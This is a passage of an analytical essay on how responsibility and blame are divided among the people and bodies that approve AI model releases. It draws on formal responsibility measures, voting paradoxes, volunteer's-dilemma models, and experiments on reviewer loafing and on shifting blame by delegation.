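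The calculation is less certain when the bodies act in turn, because it depends partly on a judgement about which imaginary situations are worth considering. Suppose the safety committee refuses first, and the board, which would also have refused, never votes. Chockler and Halpern discuss a case with the same structure, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have, so only her throw is a cause. Her degree of responsibility is 1 if the comparison can include a world where Billy throws accurately and yet somehow misses, and 1/2 if that world is too unreasonable to consider. By the same reasoning, the committee's degree could be 1 or 1/2, and the board's would be 0 in either case.

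### Blame, and the advantage of not asking

The degree of responsibility does not depend on what a person knew. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a second measure, the degree of blame, which is the expected value of a person's degree of responsibility given what they believed before acting. To calculate it, one multiplies the degree of responsibility in each situation the person thought possible by the probability they gave that situation, then adds the results.

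"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" gives the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. None of them knows who it is. They all fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, because each thought they had a one in ten chance of firing the fatal shot.

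Under this definition, a body that approves a release can keep its blame low by not testing for risks. Suppose the hypothetical safety committee believes there is a 2% chance that the new model can help criminals attack hospitals. If the model can do this, the committee's approval will be pivotal for the attacks, and if it can't, there will be no attacks to be responsible for. The committee's degree of blame for approving is therefore 0.02. Suppose also that the committee could have ordered the missing tests, and that they would have raised its estimate to 80%. It would then have had to refuse the release or accept a degree of blame of 0.8.

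Chockler and Halpern recognize the difficulty and illustrate it with a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The patient dies. Based on what the doctor believed, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. If the court agrees, it should calculate blame from what the doctor would have known after checking, which makes the degree of blame quite high. The same correction would give the safety committee a degree of blame of 0.8 if a careful committee would have ordered the tests.

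The correction is right, and it matches Thompson's rule that negligent ignorance is no excuse. But it doesn't solve the problem, because people can still argue about what a careful body would have asked. Trustees whom nobody had asked to examine the tests might successfully argue that a careful body in their position wouldn't have asked about gaps in the testing, but a committee with a written duty to check for those gaps would not. So a company that wants its overseers to be answerable has to give them a duty to inquire as well as the power to refuse.

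Knowing how others will vote can also lower blame. If a director thinks a vote for release is equally likely to be 4–3 or 7–0, the director's degree of blame for the release itself, as opposed to any harm that follows, is the average of 1 and 1/4, or 5/8. If an informal poll before the meeting shows that everybody will vote yes, the degree of blame drops to 1/4. But the poll also shows that nobody else will object, which a conscientious director might take as a reason to look harder at the release. The definition seems to get the ethics wrong here, because it counts the other directors' agreement only as a reason why one vote matters less.

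### When a committee votes on each condition separately

So far, we have assumed that people vote on the release itself. Committees often vote instead on the conditions for a decision, which can produce a result that most members oppose.

Suppose a three-member committee may release a model only if the tests were sound and the safeguards are adequate. Member A thinks both conditions hold. Member B accepts the tests but considers the safeguards too weak, and member C accepts the safeguards but distrusts the tests.

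| | Were the tests sound? | Are the safeguards adequate? | Would this member release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on each condition separately, both pass two to one and the model is released. If it votes directly on whether to release the model, members reject the release two to one. This is a version of the discursive dilemma, which the philosopher Philip Pettit introduced in 2001 and which resembles an older paradox in legal theory.

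Neither procedure is obviously mistaken. The direct vote follows what most members want, but it leaves the committee without a coherent explanation. If the chief executive asked what was wrong with the model, the committee would have to reply that a majority found the tests sound and a majority found the safeguards adequate. The separate votes give the committee clear reasons to release the model, but most members think releasing it is a bad idea.

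All three members are pivotal for that release, including B and C, who oppose it. If B had also voted against the tests, only A would have accepted them, and that condition for release would have failed. C could likewise have stopped the release by voting against the safeguards. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, B and C therefore each have a degree of responsibility of 1.

A favoured the release and can answer for it, so there is still someone to blame. All three members can oppose the outcome only if there is a third condition. With two, each member would have to reject at least one, so one of the conditions would get at least two rejections and fail. Suppose the third condition is a plan for detecting misuse after release, and that A rejects only the plan, B still rejects only the safeguards, and C still rejects only the tests. Each condition then passes by two votes to one, and the committee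 releases a model that every member would have held back.

Pettit's own example also has a committee of three, which must decide whether an employee-owned firm should cut pay to fund workplace safety measures. Da Silva (2024) reports in *Responsibility Gaps* that this remains one of the prominent cases in the debate.

### Whether a group can be responsible when no member is

Pettit concludes that such a committee can be responsible for a decision even though none of its members is. Each member opposed the decision and honestly answered the questions put to them, so it seems unfair to blame any of them. But the committee followed a deliberate procedure and could give reasons for the result, so the decision wasn't an accident. If the committee can't be responsible either, nobody is. Pettit worries that this would be "open to abuses" (quoted in *The problem of no hands*, Duijf and Van De Putte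 2021), because people could arrange their affairs so that a group did the harm and no one had to answer for it. He therefore wants to hold the group itself responsible.

Braham and van Hees replied that Pettit had reached this conclusion too quickly. Any one member could have stopped the release by voting against all three conditions. Because each member could have avoided contributing but did not, they argue, each is responsible and there is no responsibility void. Pettit's void appears only if members must answer every question sincerely. Braham and van Hees call this a normative void because it comes from a moral rule about voting, not from the voting procedure. They consider strategic voting a reasonable option. They also describe epistemic voids, in which everyone acts on a false belief that they had good reason to hold, but they think these require such peculiar conditions that committees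 need not worry about them.

Braham and van Hees's defence of strategic voting is more convincing for some committees than for others. In a parliament, few people would be shocked by a member who voted against a clause to sink a bill. In a safety review, the company asks for honest answers because it needs to know whether the tests were sound. A member who calls sound tests unsound to stop a release makes the record less reliable for everyone who later uses it. Pettit's view is therefore stronger in the case of safety reviews than Braham and van Hees allow.

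But the void still depends on a procedure that counts only the members' separate answers and gives nobody an honest way to object to the release as a whole. If B can call for a final vote, or can tell the chief executive that most of the committee opposes the release, B doesn't need to lie and is responsible for ignoring those options. A company could therefore remove the void by adding a final vote. At OpenAI, the SAG's chair makes the final decision within the group, which should prevent this kind of void there.

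Braham and van Hees are less dismissive of responsibility voids outside committees. They imagine two friends who have agreed to meet but forgotten to discuss where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither could have made this less likely, so neither is responsible. Two safety teams could fail in the same way if each had time for one set of tests, couldn't consult the other, and happened to choose the same set. In a company, though, somebody could normally have divided the work beforehand, so before concluding that nobody is responsible, an investigator should look at whoever failed to do that.

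A void is much less common than what Braham and van Hees call fragmented responsibility, in which people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Their example is a hiring committee, but a release decision can have the same structure. Suppose a committee can choose a full release, a limited release to selected customers, or no release. The chair votes for a full release, a second member for a limited one, and a third for none. The votes tie, and the chair's choice wins. The second member is responsible for the model being released in some form, since a vote for no release would have helped prevent that. The third member is responsible for the compromise losing, since a vote for it would have given it a majority. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the outcome.

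The third member bears some responsibility despite wanting no release at all, which may seem harsh. Braham and van Hees reason in the same way about the American presidential election of 2000. People in Florida who voted for Ralph Nader could have reduced George W. Bush's chances by voting for Al Gore, so they share responsibility for Bush's victory, although most of them were far from Bush politically. To avoid that responsibility, they would have had to give up expressing what they believed.

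Braham and van Hees prove that any procedure that never produces a void and never fragments responsibility must have a dictator, meaning someone who can secure any of the possible outcomes whatever the others do. The proof requires at least three possible outcomes, so it does not apply if the only options are to release a model or withhold it, but it does apply if a limited release is also possible. For a procedure without a dictator, the theorem guarantees only that some combination of votes leads to a void or to fragmentation, and that combination might never occur in practice.

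Braham and van Hees choose fragmentation over dictators because concentrated power is dangerous, and over voids because a void would let culpable managers escape blame after disasters like the sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. Fragmentation still requires someone to decide whether the member who voted for a limited release is more or less to blame than the one who voted for none, and both will dispute the answer. But investigators can work on this problem, because they have named people and can describe what each of them did.

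Duijf and Van De Putte later tested how far the reply to Pettit extends. They count a member as responsible unless the member voted in a way that avoided the decision as well as any other vote could have. If members may vote insincerely, Pettit's kind of committee never produces a responsibility void. The same is true of any procedure they study in which accepting a condition can only count in favour of a decision, or can only count against it. If a procedure settles each condition by simple majority and rules out voids, a majority of the members is responsible for whatever the group decides. These results do not cover rules under which a condition needs unanimous support.

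Duijf and Van De Putte do find responsibility voids where accepting a condition can count for or against an outcome, depending on the other conditions. Compromises are an example. The committee that votes on tests and safeguards might have to order a full release if both conditions pass, no release if both fail, and a limited release if only one passes. Accepting the safeguards would then move the committee towards a limited release if the tests have failed, but away from it if the tests have passed. On Duijf and Van De Putte's definition, a member who doesn't know how the others will vote avoids a limited release equally well with any vote, so nobody is ever responsible for it.

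That is hard to accept when all three members found the tests sound and the safeguards inadequate, and got exactly the result their answers imply. The void arises because Duijf and Van De Putte assume that members have no idea how their colleagues will vote, but members who have spent a week discussing a model usually do. Their result does help explain why people disown compromises so easily, since anyone who voted on the conditions can say they were aiming for something else.

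### Votes, approvals, delegation and silence

A stricter definition gives very different results for ordinary votes. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) count people as responsible only if at some point in the process they could have prevented the outcome regardless of what anyone else did. The table applies three of the definitions to simple decisions about a release. It assumes that the directors vote by secret ballot and that, in the last row, the three bodies answer at the same time.

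| | Chockler and Halpern | Braham and van Hees | Naumov and Tao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board approves 7–0 | 1/4 for each director | All seven | Nobody |
| Board approves 4–3 | 1 for each of the four | The four who voted yes | Nobody |
| Three bodies all give a required approval | 1 for each | All three | All three |
| One of the three bodies refuses | 1 for the body that refused | The body that refused | Nobody |

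For votes, Braham and van Hees have the best account of who deserves blame. Naumov and Tao's definition is too generous, because it would excuse all four members of a bare majority on the ground that none could have been sure of stopping the release, even though each could have stopped it. Their definition is more useful before a decision, since it identifies anyone who could guarantee that a dangerous release won't happen. When a board decides by secret ballot, no single director can guarantee that. Chockler and Halpern's number is most useful for predicting how plausible "it would have passed without me" will sound.

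The three accounts agree about who is responsible for a release that received every required approval, so responsibility for a bad release is hardest to escape under this arrangement. They disagree about refusals. In Naumov and Tao's example, launching American nuclear missiles requires an order from the president and then two officers turning keys 12 feet apart at the same moment. If the missiles fly, all three are responsible, because any of them could have prevented it. If the president orders a launch and one officer does not turn the key, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch, because neither officer could have guaranteed a launch.

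If a body is responsible only when it could have settled the matter either way, the order in which bodies act can affect who is responsible. Suppose several bodies must all approve a model's release, and they decide in turn. If the last one refuses after all the others have agreed, it is responsible for the refusal, but if an earlier one refuses, nobody is. This matters when withholding the model does harm, for example because hospitals could have used it to find their own security flaws. A company that wants someone to answer for refusals as well as releases should therefore collect approvals in a known order, even though this doesn't cover refusals by earlier bodies.

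Naumov and Tao prove that a process has no gaps in responsibility if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however events unfold, it at some point reaches a person who can secure either outcome alone. This need not always be the same person. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) considers the opposite fault, in which two or more people are responsible for the same outcome. If people act in turn and can see what the others have done, only an elected dictatorship can avoid this, and with only two people, one must be a dictator from the start. Shared responsibility can arise when one party can override another. For example, when the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, since either could have made it law.

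Naumov and Tao regard shared responsibility as generally undesirable because it may lead to a "circle of blame". For a dangerous release, it is much less worrying than a gap in which nobody is responsible. If three people could each have stopped the release, someone can question all three, and none of them is less responsible because of the other two. Anthropic's policy moves toward shared responsibility when the argument about rivals plays a major role, because it then requires more approvals, whereas an elected dictatorship would give the decision to one person.

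The idea of an elected dictatorship fits delegation best. Naumov and Tao describe a university dean who can decide a question alone but passes it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. On their definition, the committee members are never responsible, while the dean always is, because the dean could have secured either answer at the start. This is too lenient to the members, for the same reason as before, but it is right about the dean. An executive who chooses to delegate a decision remains responsible for it. OpenAI's chief executive would be in the dean's position when designating someone else to decide on a release, at least if the SSC did not intervene. An executive who needs a council's approval under the company's rules is in a different position, having never had the power to approve the release alone.

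Under all three accounts, silence counts much like consent. If a committee could have halted a release and did nothing, its inaction was pivotal, just as its signature would have been if the rules had required one. So a power to intervene makes its holder as responsible as a required approval does, provided the holder knew about the release, or should have known, in time to stop it. OpenAI's SSC could not easily claim ignorance, because it can demand reports. Anthropic's trustees could truthfully say of most releases that they learned of the decision too late to prevent it.

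## Why several reviewers can check less carefully than one

A reviewer whose approval is required must say yes or no, but does not have to examine the model first. In the hypothetical company, the safety committee relied on a test report that had no section on the attacks that followed. The chief executive and the directors may have assumed that the committee had read the report carefully, and the committee may have assumed that the directors would ask about anything it had missed. An investigator could learn from the minutes who had approved the release, but probably not who had stopped checking because they were relying on someone else to do it.

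### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose that n reviewers must each decide whether to check a model properly, without knowing what the others will do. Each reviewer who checks loses c, in time or in trouble with colleagues. One check protects everyone, but if nobody checks, every reviewer loses b, which is larger than c. Diekmann (1985) introduced this game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* and pointed out that neither choice is always best. A reviewer who knew the others' choices should check only if nobody else was going to.

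A lone reviewer always checks, because a reviewer loses c by checking and the larger amount b if nobody checks. With n identical reviewers, the only equilibrium in which they all behave alike has each reviewer independently skip the check with some probability q. Reviewers randomize only if checking and skipping have the same expected loss. A reviewer who checks always loses c, while one who skips loses b only if the other n − 1 reviewers also skip, for an expected loss of b × q^(n−1). Setting the two equal gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), so the chance that nobody checks is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

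If c is a tenth of b, two reviewers each skip the check 10% of the time, and both skip it 1% of the time. With five reviewers, each skips it 56% of the time, and nobody checks in 5.6% of cases. With ten, the figures are 77% and 7.7%. The chance that nobody checks never rises above 10% in a group of any size, so the danger is modest when c is small relative to b. But the extra reviewers bring no benefit, because each reviewer's average loss is still c, the same as a lone reviewer's, and the group is less reliable than that one person.

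The reviewers can avoid this problem by agreeing on who will check. Having one particular person check every time while the rest rely on that person is also an equilibrium. The problem arises when the reviewers have never discussed who will check, or when each has a different person in mind.

Real people are also less calculating than the players in the game. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave a $10 bonus to all but one member of each group, and let anyone volunteer to give up a small sum so that the remaining member would get a bonus too. Only the first volunteer paid. When helping cost $1 and was anonymous, about 22% of people volunteered at the first possible instant, which makes sense only for someone who wants to be the one who helps. The share was 36% when the experimenters promised to identify the paying volunteers to the whole room. When helping cost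 $4, the share was 15% with anonymity and 19% with identification.

Eager volunteers act however many others are present, so a larger group is more likely to contain one. If ten reviewers resembled the people in the $1 sessions and only the eager volunteers checked, the chance that nobody checked would be about 8% with anonymity and 1% with recognition. But counting on such people in a release review would be rash. Giving up a dollar takes a second, and everybody in the room knew that someone needed help. A reviewer looking for a fault doesn't know whether there is one, and a week of checking that turns up nothing earns little recognition.

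### How effort and shared information affect reliability

In the volunteer's dilemma, a single check catches every fault, but real checks miss some. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.8% of faults (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if each relaxes, trusting the other two, and misses 60%, then together they miss 21.6% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), which is more than the 20% that one careful reviewer would miss.

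Effort has to fall a long way before three reviewers together catch fewer faults than one careful reviewer. The group still catches more as long as each member misses fewer than about 58% of faults, which means each could catch little more than half of what the careful reviewer catches.

Shared information is harder to overcome, because it limits even reviewers who are working as hard as they can. Suppose everyone reads the same briefing from management, which hides a fault 10% of the time, and each reviewer independently misses 20% of the faults it doesn't hide. One reviewer then misses 28% of all faults and three miss 10.7%, but no number of reviewers gets below 10%. Two reviewers with separate sources, each of which independently hides a fault 10% of the time, together miss 0.28 × 0.28, or 7.8%, which is better than any number of reviewers could do with the same briefing. It is therefore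 valuable that Anthropic's board and trustees receive the staff's criticisms along with the Risk Report.

*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) presents a short formal model in which each member of a team chooses how hard to look for an error, and all of them suffer if one gets through. Each member looks less hard as the team grows. How much less, and therefore whether the team as a whole becomes more likely to miss an error, depends on how quickly the effort required rises as the chance of a miss falls.

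If every pass over the evidence takes the same effort and catches the same fraction of the remaining faults, the two effects cancel out. Three people together make as many passes as one person would alone, and they miss just as much. If reviewers get tired, so that a tenth pass takes more effort than the first, a larger team does better because it spreads the passes among more people. It does worse if the early passes take the most effort. That could well be true of a release review, where much of a part-time director's work is learning enough about the model to ask a useful question.

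### More guards at nuclear sites

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, there was strong pressure to add guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, examines the mechanisms Sagan had in mind. Guards may shirk because they expect others to do the job. People may take more risks because the extra protection makes them feel safe. An added guard may also cause a failure that defeats all the other guards, much as a fire in one engine can destroy an aircraft whose other three engines still work. A guard who secretly helps the attackers is one such failure. According to *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts in one database of guarded non-nuclear sites.

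Sagan illustrated shirking by supposing that a guard is 75% effective when alone and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on this assumption, and tried lowering each guard's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level instead. The table shows the chance that at least one guard does the job.

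| Effect of each added guard on the others | 1 guard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus 15 percentage points (Sagan) | 75% | 84% | 83% | 76% | 56% | 0% |
| Minus 15% of current level (Bunn) | 75% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 92% | 91% |
| Minus 5% of current level (Bunn) | 75% | 92% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

Two guards are the best number under Sagan's figures and five are worse than one, but five are much better than one under either set of Bunn's figures. Bunn finds the gentler decline more plausible because sites around the world employ large guard forces, and presumably wouldn't if six guards were useless. But Bunn also says that nobody had published data on the true size of the effect, so the table isn't enough to determine how many guards a site should have.

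Bunn adds that having more guards can make each one more effective. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might have persuaded them to stay. Similarly, in a safety review, a lone committee member who doubts that a model is safe may give way to a determined chief executive where three would hold out.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's mechanisms and found that failures shared by the whole force could make security fall as the number of guards rose. Shirking mainly wasted guards, though it also made the shared failures worse. The simulation uses Sagan's hypotheses, not data from real sites, but its ranking of shared failures above shirking fits the arithmetic of the management briefing. Shared failures may also be a bigger problem than lazy reviewers at a company.

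### Experiments on pairs of checkers

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task as part of a team than alone. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, looked for it in a simulated chemical plant with 36 participants, most of them students. Each participant monitored an automated system while doing two other jobs, and could verify the system's decisions by opening the raw data. Some worked alone, while the others believed that a partner was monitoring the same system and that only the pair's joint result would count.

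Out of 144 decisions, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Counting every decision that at least one partner checked, the pairs covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. An experiment this small could easily fail to detect a modest benefit. Still, adding a second person seems to have increased the number of decisions checked by only about 13, although either person would probably have checked more than 100 alone.

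Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested whether people in pairs check more carefully when they expect feedback on their own performance. Those who expected only their team's performance to be evaluated found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the two together did no better than one person. Those who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone, and the pairs did better than one person.

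Later experiments suggest that people don't always slack off when nobody will judge them individually. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), participants searched 320 imitation mammograms for a rare letter E hidden among visual noise and misleading Fs. In the first experiment, the second inspector couldn't see what the first had marked, and participants again believed that only the team's performance counted. They showed no sign of loafing. People working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than two independent solo inspectors would be expected to find between them.

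In the second experiment, Cymek showed the second inspector scripted marks and presented them as the first inspector's. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the images and then stopped, as if the colleague had become tired. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. After the marks stopped, pairs still found about twice as many targets as solo inspectors.

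The participants most likely did better because they had nothing else to do. Cymek suggests this cautiously, since the experiments differed in other ways too. In two earlier experiments that Cymek also describes, people had several tasks at once. Second inspectors put in much less effort when they could see a reliable colleague's results, but showed no drop when they couldn't. Directors and chief executives have many other tasks, and they normally see a recommendation before they decide. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, loafing should be worse among them than among full-time testers, although neither group took part in these experiments.

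### Double checks in hospitals and breast screening

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a risky drug before a patient receives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, found 13 relevant studies but too little evidence that the second check reduces errors. Only three were of good quality, and two of those compared error rates. In a Finnish hospital, the odds of an error were less than half as high when a dose was double-checked. In a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, 33% caught a planted dosing error when the rules called for a double check, compared with 9% with a single check. The difference is large, but the sample was small and the two groups were handling different drugs.

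The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, agreeing that good studies were scarce but defending the judicious use of independent checks. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) watched nurses treating children in hospital. The nurses nearly always carried out the required double checks, but rarely did so independently. Usually the first nurse told the second what information to confirm. Errors were no rarer or less severe with these primed checks than with a single check, although a double check took more than six minutes on average.

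A second signature is weak evidence of a second inspection. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a free colleague and a belief that the risk was low made nurses less likely to follow the double-checking procedure. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, participants performed a median of one of the seven items in the double check.

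The evidence for independent checks is better in other fields. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together.

In breast screening, a second reader finds cancers that the first one missed. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms, each of which two readers assessed without seeing the other's verdict. The first readers' recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses, and the second readers' led to another 82, an increase of 13%. The second readers recalled 612 more women to find those 82, and further tests found no cancer in the other 530.

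A second reviewer can add much less than they would if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, radiologists caught 63.9% of cancers alone and 68.6% in pairs. If their misses had been independent, pairs would have caught about 87%. Some tumours probably barely show on the image, and a second look at the same image helps little with those. A different kind of reader did help. Two of the eight radiologists were specialists in breast imaging, and they found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader caught.

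### What makes an added reviewer useful

The radiologists made separate judgements from the same information. A company can easily get the benefit of separate judgements by asking reviewers to write down their conclusions before they see anyone else's. But this would not have been enough in the hypothetical company. If the safety committee and the board had each read the test report alone and carefully, they might have noticed that a section was missing, but neither could have learned from the report whether the model could help attack hospitals. To learn that, at least one of them needed separate information, such as tests it had ordered itself or a private conversation with the testers.

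Reviewers should also have separate questions, at least in part. Loafing is more common when people's contributions duplicate each other, as Cymek notes in surveying earlier research. A reviewer who alone must determine whether the model helps with cyberattacks is like the lone reviewer in the volunteer's dilemma, who always checks. But nobody else catches that person's mistakes. If three reviewers take one question each and miss 20% of faults, the company misses 20%. If all three instead covered every question, and checked less carefully so that each missed 40%, the company would miss 6.4%. Dividing the questions completely makes sense only if loafing would otherwise be severe, or if the questions need different expertise. For the most serious risks, a company should probably give each question one main reviewer and have a second person test the answer using other evidence.

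Finally, each reviewer should individually record what they examined, what they concluded and what they did not look at. Expecting individual feedback restored participants' effort in Cymek's 2018 experiments, and recognition increased volunteering in Bergstrom and colleagues' sessions where volunteering cost less. A joint statement that "the committee reviewed the evidence" gives its members neither incentive, and five people could sign it when only one of them has opened the file.

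Recording each reviewer's findings individually may lead to more false alarms, because a reviewer who fears being on record as missing something has a reason to object to everything. In Cymek's second 2024 experiment, first inspectors, who knew that a colleague would see their marks, made more false alarms on average than people working alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. A company that adds careful reviewers should expect some mistaken objections and needs someone with the time and expertise to look into them.

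## Whether delegating or sharing a decision reduces blame

A chief executive who lets a committee decide on a release may hope for less blame if the release goes wrong. Economists have tested this in laboratory experiments where people can enrich themselves at the expense of others, who can then punish them. People get less blame for a bad decision when they delegate it. Sharing a decision seems to reduce blame too, but the evidence is more mixed, and the person who proposed the decision probably benefits least. Some people behave worse in groups because they can tell themselves that they made no difference.

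### Who gets punished after delegation

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into anonymous groups of four, each with an allocator, a possible delegate and two receivers. Each group had 20 points to divide, and each point was worth about $2.40. The allocator could choose a fair split, which gave everyone 5 points, or an unfair one, which gave the allocator and the delegate 9 each and the receivers 1 each. The allocator could also pass the choice to the delegate, who then had to pick one of the same two splits.

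Afterwards, one receiver could give up one point to take up to seven points from the other players, in any combination. Every receiver had to state in advance what they would do in each situation, so the experiment shows how the same person would treat a direct choice and a delegated one. The table gives the average punishment after an unfair split. The last two rows come from variants with other participants.

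| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from the allocator | Points taken from the other player |
|---|---|---|
| The allocator chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The allocator delegated, and the delegate chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The same, but the allocator had no power to choose it directly | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| The allocator let a die decide | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating cut the allocator's punishment by about 70%. Total punishment hardly changed (5.0 points after a direct choice and 5.3 after a delegated one), so the punishment mostly moved to the delegate. Receivers still punished the allocator somewhat, taking 1.31 points when the delegate was unfair but only 0.24 when the delegate was fair, although the allocator had done the same thing in both cases.

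The total punishment may have stayed the same partly because each receiver had only seven points to assign. Of the 71 receivers, 29 would have spent all seven on an allocator who chose the unfair split directly, so they could not have punished two people that severely. A board, however, can dismiss both its chief executive and its head of safety, so blaming one more need not mean blaming the other less.

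Even delegating to a die gave allocators some protection. Everyone knew that the die would pick the unfair split 40% of the time. When it did, allocators who had used it lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for those in the same variant who chose the unfair split themselves. A die protects allocators less than a person does, presumably because nobody can punish a die.

Allocators seem to have understood this. When receivers could not punish, 17% of allocators delegated, compared with 56% when receivers could. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, with an expected 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. In a version with ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. Receivers punished allocators who delegated no more harshly at the end than at the start, so they either did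 not recognize the tactic or did not mind it.

### What observers think a delegator has done

Naumov and Tao's dean, who could have decided a question alone but passed it to a committee, remained fully responsible for the outcome. Bartling and Fischbacher's receivers were much more lenient toward allocators who delegated, and a simple measure of responsibility explains most of their leniency. An observer starts with an estimate of how likely the unfair split is. Each choice then raises or lowers that probability, and a person's responsibility is their share of the total increase. Most people expected allocators and delegates to be about equally likely to choose the unfair split, so delegating barely changed its probability. The measure therefore assigned 2% of the responsibility to the allocator and 98% to the delegate. It explained 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 21% for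 a measure based on how unequal the outcome was and 29% for one based on how unkind each player's intentions were.

The same measure can assign much more responsibility to the person who delegates when observers know something about the delegate. Suppose observers think there is a 30% chance that a company will release a dangerous model. The chief executive then hands the decision to a deputy known to want the release, which raises their estimate to 80%, and the deputy approves it. The chief executive has added 50 percentage points and the deputy 20, so the chief executive carries 71% of the responsibility. Executives usually choose their delegates, but the allocator in the laboratory had no choice and knew nothing about the delegate on offer.

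The measure does not explain everything. Oexl and Zachary Grossman ran a similar experiment in California in which the delegate could not choose the fair split. The allocator could divide $20 equally among four people, or take $9, give $9 to the delegate, and leave one receiver with $2 and the other with nothing. If the allocator delegated, the delegate decided only which receiver would get the $2. Delegating therefore made it obvious that the allocator wanted an unfair result, and the delegate could not make one more or less likely.

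Receivers still shifted some of the blame to the delegate. They took $2.58 on average from an allocator who chose an unfair split directly and $1.92 from one who delegated, while the amount they took from the delegate rose from $0.95 to $1.72. Delegating to someone powerless therefore reduced the allocator's punishment by only about a quarter, less than delegating to someone with a real choice. In a second version, the delegate only clicked a button that made a computer pick the loser. Receivers then did not take significantly more from the delegate than when the allocator had chosen.

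A safety committee could be in the position of Oexl's delegate if the chief executive let it choose between two launch plans but not decide whether to launch. Its members would probably get some of the blame for a bad release they had no power to prevent. They might not expect this, since the delegates in the experiment greatly underestimated how much they would be punished.

Oexl also gives the example of the drug company Merck, which sold the rights to a cancer drug to a smaller company, Ovation, which then raised the drug's price more than tenfold. The public generally did not hold Merck responsible, although a high enough price for the rights might have left Ovation with little choice but to charge more.

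### When shifting blame fails

In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, a spokesperson sometimes announced an unfair split that someone else had chosen. Receivers punished both the spokesperson and the decision maker more often and more heavily than when the decision maker announced the split, at least when there was room for shifting blame. The difference came from how the spokespersons delivered the message. An executive who makes the decision behind a bad release but has a colleague explain it may therefore make things worse for both of them.

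People also blame others for outcomes that nobody controlled. In *Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013), an agent chose between a lottery and a safe payment on behalf of someone else, who then decided how much to pay the agent. Agents were paid less when the option they hadn't picked would have turned out better. People might likewise blame an executive for holding back a model that later proved harmless, even if the caution was sensible at the time.

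Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, raises a more basic doubt about whether these games measure blame, because participants may not think an unequal split of money is blameworthy. Some probably don't, since 19 of 71 receivers in Bartling and Fischbacher's main experiment would not have punished anyone when the allocator chose the unfair split. But dislike of inequality alone can't explain the results, because the allocator and the delegate ended up equally rich and receivers mainly punished the one who had chosen. Hill's objection is a better reason to be careful about the size of the effect than to reject the games as a measure of blame. Delegation may deflect mild annoyance at a stranger's greed more easily than anger about a serious harm, such as a hospital losing its computers.

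### Whether delegation leads to worse decisions

Shifting blame to the wrong person is unfair, but it matters more if it also leads to worse decisions. Bartling and Fischbacher's results are fairly reassuring on this point. When receivers could punish, the unfair split occurred in 38% of groups without delegation and 39% of groups with it. Many allocators who might otherwise have chosen the unfair split delegated instead, and 60% of the delegates chose the fair one. The delegates knew they would take most of the punishment for an unfair split, which probably deterred them from choosing it. When nobody could punish, unfair splits were more common with delegation (80%) than without it (65%), though each figure comes from only about 35 groups.

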